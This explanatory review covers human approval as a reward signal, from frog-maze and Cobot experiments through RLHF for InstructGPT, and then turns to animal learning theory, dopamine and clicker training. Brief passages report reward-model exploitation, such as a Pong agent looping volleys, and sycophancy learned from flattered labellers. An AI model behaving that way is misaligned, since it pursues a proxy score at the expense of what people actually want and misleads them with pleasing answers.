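# Human Approval as a Reward Signal: Timing, Reliability and Known Failures

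## What does it mean to specify a reward by human approval?

In training by human approval, a person watches what a learner does and signals whether it was good or bad, and the learner comes to do more of what drew the good signals. Parents, dog trainers and companies that build chatbots all use this method. The approval signal can be, for example, a word of praise, a key press, a rating or an emoji. In machine learning, this is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Normally a programmer writes the formula that produces the score, but in training by approval, people's reactions replace the formula.

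One small experiment has all the parts of a reward specified by human approval. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The frog moves by itself, about one step every 0.8 seconds, and the trainer cannot steer it. Pressing "/" rewards what the frog has just done and flashes the screen blue; pressing "z" punishes it and flashes the screen red. Knox and Stone told the trainers that rapid presses send a stronger signal and that small delays do no harm, but not that each press enters the program as +1 or −1. The quickest route to the water takes 19 steps, and trainers whose frogs were in the faster half stood to earn 25% more.

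The frog is the *agent*, the part of the system that acts. Its *state* is its situation, here the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right (a move into a wall leaves it where it was). A *policy* is the agent's current rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. Before a key press can become a reward, the software has to determine which of the frog's recent moves the press was about.

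An agent that looked only at the next reward would have no use for a move that pays off later. Reinforcement learning therefore usually judges behaviour by its *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a trainer presses "/" only once, as the frog takes its nineteenth step and reaches the water. Seen from the start of the maze, that press is worth 0.83 at γ = 0.99, 0.15 at γ = 0.9 and almost nothing at γ = 0.7. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic because the return is just the next reward, so the trainer's presses have to identify the right move in every cell on the route.

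The *value* of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

A state also has a value, which is the total future reward expected from that state when the policy chooses the first action as well as the later ones. The learner has to estimate these values from the rewards it receives.

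### Why anyone uses approval

The trainer isn't really needed for this maze, because a programmer could write the reward in one line, with 0 for reaching the water and −1 for every other step. Approval is useful where no such line exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures "clean table" will often give high scores to behaviour the owner does not want. But the owner can see whether the table is clean. In one test, the researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, for which they saw no obvious reward formula. They compared 900 pairs of short clips of its attempts in under an hour, and Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

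Besides writing a formula, a person can teach a machine by demonstration or advice, and *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) compares both with approval. To demonstrate, a teacher must be able to do the task with the robot's body, which may have too many joints to control with a joystick. Advice requires a machine that understands it, which was a serious obstacle in 2009 and is a much smaller one now. Approval only requires a person to recognise good and bad behaviour when they see it. But a press of "z" carries very little information, because it doesn't show what was wrong or what would have been better.

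### The forms an approval signal takes

The maze uses live scalar reward. The trainer reacts while the behaviour is still happening, and the rate of pressing shows how strong the reaction is. A person has to keep giving feedback for as long as the agent is learning, which Christiano and colleagues considered prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

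People can also rate behaviour after the fact. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers to rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. They used these ratings to evaluate their models but trained on rankings. One reason to prefer rankings is that people struggle to give consistent absolute ratings, and Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get.

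In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, a person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to judge, which takes three to five seconds. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, adds that it is hard to tell whether a single movement is good when the body is non-human and has many joints, so it is more natural to ask people which of several stretches of behaviour they prefer. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores even when Christiano and colleagues removed human inconsistency by replacing the person with a program that knew the true score. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither method did consistently better.

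Reactions collected from users cost nothing extra but are the messiest form of human approval. *Cobot* describes a software agent of the same name that Isbell, Shelton and colleagues released into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. From May 2000, anyone there could train it with the commands "reward" and "punish". The program also counted gestures that the regulars already used with each other, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 people, 218 of whom supplied twenty or fewer. Some of those reactions were to the wrong behaviour, because Cobot also replied to people who addressed it and not everyone could tell these replies from the actions being trained.

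Cobot's average reward fell over the five months even though it was learning. One user, who supplied 594 of the events, liked "roll calls", a local word game. Cobot learned to choose them 99% of the time for that user, who then gave feedback less often. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, was a poor one for this setting. Users who stop giving feedback may be content, bored with the agent, or gone.

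### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons the usual data for training chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text, and proceeded in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used some 13,000 prompts and produced the starting model for what followed.
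2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. From these the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, its prediction of how much the labellers would approve.
3. On about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

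Researchers can repeat the last two steps, gathering fresh comparisons on the improved model.

Step 2 needs a rule that connects rewards, which nobody observes, with choices, which the labellers actually made. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

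Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the probability of a win. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-rated option a 73% chance and a lead of three gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(preferred ≻ rejected) over all the pairs.

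The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is any good. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

The reward model is also a rough instrument. In a cross-check it predicted the choices of labellers it had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. A language model under strong pressure to score well may find responses that the reward model overrates. Step 3 therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the algorithm maximises the average of

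$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and β sets how much drift costs. If the response is exactly as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is zero and so is the penalty. If it has become ten times likelier, the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, hence the common name "KL penalty". The time horizon of the maze has disappeared: the model receives one prompt, gives one response and collects one score from the reward model, and the episode ends.

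Judged by human approval, the procedure worked well. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many.

### What the trainer wants and what the algorithm maximises

Knox and Stone distinguish two meanings of "goal". The *task objective* is what the trainer wants done, such as getting the frog to the water as fast as possible. The *learning objective* is the quantity that the algorithm maximises, such as the discounted sum of the reward it predicts from the trainer. The trainer cares only about the task objective, but the agent has no access to it. An agent can therefore do very well on the learning objective and still fail at the task, as many agents in their article did.

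Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong, a table-tennis video game. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that scoring one is good. The agent learned correctly from this flawed reward, keeping the ball in play in long volleys that repeated the same sequence over and over.

The gap can be subtler in a language model. InstructGPT was meant to follow users' instructions helpfully and safely, but the people who judged its responses had not written the prompts and had to guess what the writers meant. The training labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

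When the two objectives differ, the designer could instruct trainers to give reward the way the algorithm requires. Knox and Stone grant that people do adjust to the agent they are training, but they say the designer should instead choose a learning objective that suits how people naturally give reward. That seems right for any system meant for the general public, since most of its trainers will never read the instructions.

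### A short history

Cobot fed people's reactions into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. TAMER, which Knox and colleagues described in 2009, instead learns to predict the trainer's reward and takes the action with the highest prediction. Its agents cleared about 66 lines per game of Tetris by their third game, when the self-taught programs in the comparison were clearing five or none. Most of those programs went on to far higher scores after hundreds or thousands of games. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks and reduced human feedback to less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

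InstructGPT applied the same idea to general instructions in 2022, and ChatGPT and its competitors followed. By 2026 human approval had become one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF alongside automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, and rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies one by one before software combines the results into a number. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models trained on preferences suit almost any task but need human judgments and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese laboratory's report on its models of that name, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks,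 the laboratory replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which judges responses using rubrics and learns to do so with only a small set of human annotations. Human approval still enters through those annotations, but the model does nearly all of the judging.

### Three ways for approval to fail

Approval can come at the wrong time. The frog moves every 0.8 seconds and the trainer needs a moment to react, so a press meant for a good turn may arrive after the frog has walked into a wall. The frog may then learn the wrong thing even though the trainer judged the turn correctly.

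Approval can also be mistaken. A labeller may overlook an error in a confident answer, or prefer an answer because it is flattering. Training on such preferences can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Matching signals to behaviour more precisely does not fix these mistakes, because the signal is already attached to the right behaviour and the labeller has misjudged it.

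A learner may also have no reason to seek approval. This possibility is easy to overlook in software, because a programmer builds the algorithm to increase a number and defines approval as that number. In clicker training, by contrast, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the trainer must teach the dog to associate the sound of a small clicking device with reinforcement, typically food, before the click can serve as a reward by itself. Without that training, even a perfectly timed click for the right trick does not reward the dog.

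## How does a signal become an expectation that guides action?

A training click works on a dog only once the dog expects food to follow. According to the standard theory, animals form such expectations by learning from surprise. The difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected is called the *prediction error*, and the animal corrects its expectation by some fraction of that error.

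Suppose a trainer says "good" and gives the dog a piece of food straight afterwards. Let the food be worth 1, and let V be the value of the word, which here is simply the reward the dog expects on hearing it. In its simplest form, the rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 changes V after each pairing like this:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here r is the reward received, r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far one experience moves the expectation. With α = 0.5 and a word whose expectation V starts at 0, the first three pairings go as follows.

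| Pairing | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each pairing closes half of the remaining gap. By the tenth, the value is 0.999, and further pairings barely change it. If the trainer keeps saying "good" but stops giving food, the errors turn negative and the value halves each time, which psychologists call *extinction*.

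### Food that follows only sometimes

Now suppose food follows the word on a random 40% of occasions. With a learning rate of 0.5, each rewarded word moves the value halfway to 1, and each unrewarded word moves it halfway to 0. The value averages 0.4 over time, but at such a high learning rate it keeps fluctuating. From 0.4, one rewarded word raises it to 0.7 and one unrewarded word lowers it to 0.2. A lower learning rate gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to reach it.

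This simple rule predicts the opposite of a well-known finding. Once rewards stop, animals that were rewarded only some of the time often keep responding for longer than animals that were rewarded every time. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits this *partial reinforcement extinction effect* to the psychologist Humphreys. Under the rule, at α = 0.5, a value of 1 takes four unrewarded words to fall below 0.1, while a value of 0.4 takes only three.

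The effect also appears in children. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children had to learn a rule for a sequence of responses, with either constant or occasional reward. During learning, the constantly rewarded children got 74.9% of responses right, compared with 65.7% for the occasionally rewarded children. After the rewards stopped, the constantly rewarded children did worse, with 51.3% right compared with 58.7%.

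While rewards were still coming, the children with constant reward learned faster than those with unreliable reward. The extinction phase instead measures how readily a learner gives up when rewards end, which depends on how different the new situation looks. After constant reward, a single miss is unlike anything in training. After 40% reward, any run of five tries has about an 8% chance of bringing nothing, so five misses in a row are only weak evidence that rewards have ended. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* explains the effect in this way. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a related account that counts the expected rewards that failed to arrive. Ten unrewarded tries amount to ten missing rewards for a learner used to constant reward, but only four for one used to 40% reward.

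*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on therapy for autism and related conditions, describes two older explanations for why occasional reward makes a behaviour last. According to frustration theory, the occasionally rewarded animal has learned to respond while it anticipates frustration. According to sequential theory, it has learned that a run of failures tends to end in a reward. Whichever is right, the learner must store more than one number per cue. The order of training matters because constant reward establishes a behaviour quickly and occasional reward then makes it last.

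### Food that comes anyway

A word can come before food many times and still acquire no value. Imagine that food arrives 40% of the time when the trainer says "good", and just as often in equal stretches of silence. To deal with such cases, Rescorla and Wagner made all the cues present at one moment share a single prediction:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha \Big(r - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

The room is also a cue, and it is always present. During the silences, the dog comes to expect 0.4 from the room alone. When the word sounds, the room already accounts for that 0.4, so the average error is zero and the word's value settles at 0. If food came during only 10% of the silences, the room would settle at 0.1 and the word at 0.3. The word's value settles at the difference between the two probabilities. This difference is the word's *contingency*, or how much more likely food is with the word than without it.

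Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, had already found this pattern in rats ("CS" means conditioned stimulus, the cue). The experiments used electric shock because fear is easy to measure. A rat pressing a bar for food slows down or stops when a cue frightens it. The measure, called a suppression ratio, is the rate of pressing during the cue divided by the sum of the rates during and just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops altogether.

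In the first experiment, 24 rats heard twelve two-minute tones in each of five sessions. Eight of them received twelve shocks per session at random times, about 2.4 of them during tones. Another eight had the same schedule, except that Rescorla left out every shock outside a tone. The last eight received 2.4 shocks per session at random times. Only the rats whose shocks all came during tones learned to fear the tone, even though the rats with twelve random shocks had just as many pairings of tone and shock.

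The second experiment varied the chance of shock during the tone and outside it across 80 rats. Some had a 40% chance of shock in any two minutes, whether or not the tone was playing. Over the five sessions they would have had about 24 shocks during tones, yet they showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 10% chance during the tone and none outside it had about six shocks during tones and feared the tone considerably more.

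Rescorla considered another explanation, in which the rats learned the pairing but attended less to the tone in the test because shocks also came at other times. This would explain these results, but not earlier experiments in which a cue that came only when shocks were absent actively reduced fear. If the same holds for treats, a trainer who hands them out all day makes the word "good" worthless as a signal, even if the trainer never misuses the word.

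### Food that another cue already predicts

Suppose the dog has learned to expect food from the rustle of the treat bag, so that the rustle has a value of 1. The trainer now begins to say "good" at the same moment as the rustle. The total prediction is 1 and the food is worth 1, so the error is 0. The rustle *blocks* the word, which gains no value however often the trainer repeats it. If the rustle has been paired with food only twice and has a value of 0.75, the first trial with both cues leaves an error of 0.25. Each cue gains half of that, which brings the total to 1, and the word stops at 0.125. If both cues had started at 0, each would have reached 0.5.

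Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, discovered blocking in rats. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) used the same bar-pressing measure. In training, a noise, a light or both lasted three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. Some rats were trained first with the noise alone and then with the noise and light together. Kamin then tested their fear of the light alone. The table adds two groups from a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*.

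| Trials with noise alone | Trials with noise and light | Suppression ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.44 |

Rats without earlier training almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats with sixteen earlier noise trials hardly reacted, showing no more fear than rats that had never had the light paired with shock. Tripling the number of joint trials made no difference. Four earlier noise trials produced a partial block, as the formula predicts.

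The rats had noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess. Among 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light accompanied the noise, before they could learn whether a shock would follow. The rats also learned quickly when the light meant that no shock would come. After one such trial their ratio was 0.31, compared with 0.02 for rats that had heard the noise alone without a shock. In the blocking experiment, the light added no information about the shock beyond what the noise already provided.

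Prediction error is only one possible explanation of blocking. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish theories in which an expected shock no longer produces learning, such as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from theories in which a redundant cue becomes harder to learn about. Blocking alone does not show which kind of theory is right.

Blocking can also be hard to reproduce. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports fifteen experiments with rats and mice, none of which showed it. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) attributes these results to the methods. In ten of the experiments both cues were sounds, so fear or expectation could spread from the old cue to the new one. In three others the comparison animals had not learned about the new cue either, so there was no learning to block. Maes and colleagues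 had replied to an earlier critic that such spreading is limited when one of the cues is new, and that the results still showed no blocking without the three disputed experiments. Since many laboratories have produced blocking in several species, the effect is probably real but sensitive to the choice of cues. A trainer whose praise always arrives with the sight of the treat may be wasting the praise.

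### Food that comes late

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats the word and the food as parts of one event. If the food comes later, the learner has to carry its expectation across the gap. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, corrects the expectation at each moment by comparing it with the expectation a moment later:

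$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t \qquad\qquad V_t \leftarrow V_t + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The prediction error δ now depends on both the reward that arrives and any change in the reward the learner expects from then on. An animal can therefore learn as soon as its expectations improve, before the reward itself arrives.

Suppose food comes five seconds after the word, with γ = 0.9 per second. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) splits a cue into a series of moments (the cue itself, one second after it, two seconds after it), each with its own adjustable value. On the first trial, only the moment of the food gains value, rising to 0.5. On the second trial, the moment one second earlier rises by half of 0.9 × 0.5, to 0.225. Value spreads back by one second per trial, so the word gains nothing until the sixth trial, and then only about 0.01. With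 immediate food, its value would be 0.98 by then. After many trials, the word settles at 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A delay therefore lowers the final value and slows learning, although programmers can speed up learning with a fading record of recent moments that lets one reward update all of them.

TD learning also explains how a word can act as a reward. In the example with immediate food, the value of "good" might have reached 0.875 when the dog happens to sit and the trainer says "good". No food has arrived yet, but the dog now expects it, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0 = 0.79. The same error trains the choice of action, raising the value of sitting from 0 to 0.39 and making the dog more likely to sit again. A *conditioned reinforcer* is a stimulus that strengthens behaviour in this way only because it has come to predict something already rewarding.

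The word "good" gradually loses its value if the trainer stops following it with food. If no food follows this first "good", the word's value halves to 0.44. When the dog sits again and hears "good", the word is worth 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.39 from one step away. The dog already expects exactly that from sitting, so the error is zero and sitting gains no value. At the third "good" without food, the error is negative and the dog becomes less inclined to sit. A lower learning rate would spread this decline over more trials.

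Conditioned reinforcers may also explain why early experiments on delay disagreed so much. In a Yale University study of rats, Perin cited one experiment in which animals learned to dig through sawdust for food equally well whether the food came at once or after 30 seconds, and another in which a five-minute delay did not impair maze learning. If the place where food appears has come to predict food, reaching it is already rewarding, so the animal does not have to wait for a reward. By the mid-1950s, psychologists thought that the longest delay over which an animal can learn depends on how effective these reinforcers are.

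Other experiments show that delaying a reward clearly weakens responding. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, rats pressed a lever for food that came after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, and by the tenth session they pressed markedly less at longer delays. Some of the rats had damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. They pressed more than the comparison rats when there was no delay, but less at 10 and 20 seconds. The damage had evidently made it harder to connect a press with food that came later, rather than making food less rewarding or the lever harder to learn. Delay also matters when animals don't have to act to get food. In *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, animals responded less to cues that led to food after 40 seconds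 than to cues that led to food after 10.

*Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* measured how far back in time one food reward reaches, by checking how likely each of a rat's recent responses was to reappear in the next interval. A falling exponential described the results:

$$\text{influence} = c\,e^{-\lambda t} + b$$

Here t is the time between the response and the food, b is the level to which the influence eventually falls, and c is the height of the curve above that level at t = 0. Apart from b and c, the curve has the same shape as the discount γᵗ. A γ of 0.9 per second corresponds to a λ of about 0.105.

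### A brain signal that resembles the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release onto regions involved in motivation and action. Schultz and colleagues list several older findings that connect it with reward. For example, rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often in preference to food, and animals learn more slowly when a drug blocks dopamine's receptors. The stronger evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in monkeys that earned a drop of fruit juice by touching a lever when a small light came on.

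Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after a monkey got juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light that preceded the juice came on and no longer reacted to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. The drop came more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the moment, so the brain must have stored when to expect the juice as well as whether to expect it.

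These are the values δ should take: positive for an unexpected reward, zero for a fully expected one and negative for a missing one. Schultz and colleagues ran the TD equations on a cue that came 20 time steps before a reward, and the simulated error moved from the reward to the cue, as the neurons' bursts had. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later experiment that also tested the size of the responses. In its multistep task, the chance of reward rose towards the end of a sequence, and the neurons' responses closely followed the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the monkey's prediction.

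The dopamine response's shift to the cue could carry learning across a delay, because the cue triggers a burst of dopamine before the food arrives. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* offers a hypothesis on this basis that if the response fails to shift, a delay of even a few seconds should weaken a reward's effect, and occasional rewards should teach more slowly.

### The dispute over what dopamine does

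Whether animals learn from prediction errors is again an open question. Some of the strongest recent evidence against this standard account concerns the time between rewards.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone before each drop of sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 pairings a day, while another waited about 600 seconds and had six. Mice show that they expect the drop by licking before it arrives. Those with short waits began to do so after 94 pairings on average, and those with long waits after 8.8. The total training time was the same, so leaving out nine of every ten pairings did not slow learning. Gaps of 30 and 300 seconds gave the same tenfold ratio, and a dopamine response to the tone also appeared in a tenth as many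 trials. The proportion failed to hold only at one-hour gaps, where the mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

Burke and colleagues tested other explanations. Mice that had only six pairings a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned slowly, so the effect did not come from the animals being fresher or thirstier. Keeping these mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last pairing did not make them learn faster. Extra tones that predicted nothing did not slow learning in the mice with long waits between pairings, and extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only a little. Learning speed depended on the time between deliveries of the particular reward that the tone predicted.

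Another group of mice heard a tone about once a minute, but only half of the tones led to sugar water. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the 94 needed by mice rewarded after every tone, so they learned about twice as much from each reward. But they didn't learn meaningfully sooner, since they needed 87 tones compared with 94. Two of the ten never learned to lick in advance, and the others ended up licking less than half as fast as mice rewarded every time.

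The explanation that Burke and colleagues favour is that mice learn backwards. In their model, called ANCCR, the animal does not use each tone to update how often food follows. It waits for food, checks whether a tone came before it, and converts the answer with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{food} \mid \text{tone}) = p(\text{tone} \mid \text{food}) \times \frac{p(\text{food})}{p(\text{tone})}$$

Suppose a tone sounds ten times in an hour and food comes five times, always after a tone. Looking back, a tone came before food 100% of the time. Food is half as frequent as the tone, so looking forward, food follows 50% of tones. This conversion is valid only if the backward percentage and the relative frequency of food and tones cover the same stretch of the past. The animal can continuously update its counts of tones and food, but it can check what came before food only when food arrives. If food comes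 a tenth as often, each check has to count ten times as much, which produces the proportion found in the mice.

TD learning can imitate the result if the modeller makes the learning rate grow with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues consider this ad hoc, because TD learning updates at every moment and gives no reason for such a rule. They also found that the timing of the dopamine signals conflicted with the usual version of TD learning, which predicts that a missing reward will produce a negative error as soon as the tone has positive value. In the mice with 50% reward, the burst at the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip for missing food appeared only after about 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a version of TD that learns the association before the timing of the reward might still fit.

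*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) presents a rival to ANCCR, in which the amount of information a cue gives about when the reward will come predicts behaviour. This also explains why spacing helps. But according to Burke and colleagues, theories of this kind usually predict that halving the chance of reward leaves the number of rewards needed for learning unchanged, and in their mice that number halved.

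*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* gives dopamine a different role, in which it sets how much an animal learns from an error that comes from elsewhere. The two roles lead to opposite predictions about extra dopamine given only on trials where the animal has already licked in preparation. Errors on those trials are negative on average, so the extra dopamine should weaken the habit of licking early if dopamine sets the learning rate, but strengthen it if dopamine directly reinforces behaviour.

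Direct stimulation experiments also challenge accounts in which dopamine simply reinforces the last choice. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, animals made a choice that led to a second stage, where they might receive a reward. Dopamine rose sharply after rewards and fell after misses, but artificially stimulating the dopamine neurons at that moment did not make the animals repeat their choice. It only made them start the next trial sooner. In that task, the animals seem to have used the reward as evidence about which option was currently good, and to have been able to do so without the dopamine burst.

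## Why does praise sometimes fail to motivate people and animals?

Praise might be pleasant in itself, as food is, or it might work only because good things tend to follow it. If the second explanation is right, praise should do little to motivate a learner who hears it often and seldom gets anything else. Pet dogs are a good test, since many owners talk to them all day without giving them anything.

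In *Shut up and pet me!*, Feuerbacher and Wynne (2015) let dogs choose between petting and spoken praise and recorded how long the dogs spent with each. Both shelter dogs and pet dogs preferred petting, and pet dogs did so whether the person was a stranger or their owner. A second experiment offered only one option at a time, over eight three-minute sessions. Dogs stayed no closer to a person who praised them than to one who didn't interact with them, even when the person was their owner. They showed no sign of tiring of petting. In a blog post on the study, Feuerbacher suggested that people's chatter to dogs may be "more for us than for them".

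The experiments measured whether dogs stayed close to a person, not whether they learned anything. A dog that doesn't value praise as social contact might still use the word "good" as a sign that it has done the right thing and that food is coming.

### Adding a word or a click to food

In *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016) tested whether adding a sound to a food reward helps dogs learn. They taught 51 dogs to open a bread box with their muzzles, rewarding one group with food and a click, another with food and a spoken word ("bravo"), and a third with food alone. Once a dog had succeeded eight times in a row, it had to apply the skill in two new tests. All three groups learned the skill and transferred it equally well.

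*The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) reports three larger trials with shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks, which were unlikely to have had any training. Each puppy first got twenty pieces of hot dog, accompanied by a click, the made-up word "chee" or no sound. In the first trial, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer, starting at one second and adding three seconds after every three successful sits in a row. Puppies trained with food alone reached clearly longer sits than those that also heard "chee", a difference of 0.76 standard deviations. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. In the other two trials, the puppies learned to touch a cone from further and further away or to pick out particular wooden blocks, and the three methods worked equally well.

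Gilchrist and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. Puppies learning to stay made more progress with food alone than with a clicker, but the method made no difference to puppies learning to wave. Perhaps a sound disturbs a young dog trying to keep still.

*Function matters*, a review of clicker research, found no benefit from adding a click to food in four of five studies. The fifth found a benefit, but its trainers also sounded a tone after mistakes, which may have caused the improvement. The review notes, however, that these studies taught simple behaviours and gave food soon after them. Food that arrives almost at once can reinforce a behaviour without a click.

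A signal matters far more when food is delayed. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, a study of miniature pigs, cites an experiment in which rats had to learn a discrimination to get delayed food. Rats that got an immediate signal that food was coming needed about 20 trials, while those that waited five seconds without a signal needed a median of 580.

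A click can also keep a behaviour going after the food stops. In another experiment that Gilchrist and colleagues describe, dogs learned to touch a cone for food, either with or without a click. After the food ended, the clicker-trained dogs still heard clicks and kept touching the cone for significantly longer than the others. A similar experiment with horses did not find this effect. A marker signal did help in a randomised trial with 28 detection dogs, according to a summary on the website Behaviorist Book Club. A click could plausibly be useful in detection work because the work requires very precise timing.

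Praise or a click is most useful when a dog trainer cannot give a treat quickly, provided that the dog has already learned to expect a treat after the praise or click. A trainer who always has a treat ready therefore loses little by staying silent.

### Building up the value of praise

Social rewards such as a smile drive learning in most people much as food and money do, according to *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, a study of a genetic condition. Sailer, Wurm and Pfabigan (2023) likewise found that social feedback worked about as well as non-social feedback in an online task (*Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning*). But a smile in such a task also shows which choice was right, so a person can learn from it without valuing the smile.

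Praise for something a child can already do doesn't provide that information. *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) cites a study in which researchers praised six preschoolers for tasks they had already mastered. Praise was an effective reinforcer for only two of them, one with autism and one with a developmental delay. The other four included all three children who had no diagnosis. Praise is the social reinforcer that behaviour analysts use most, according to the same paper.

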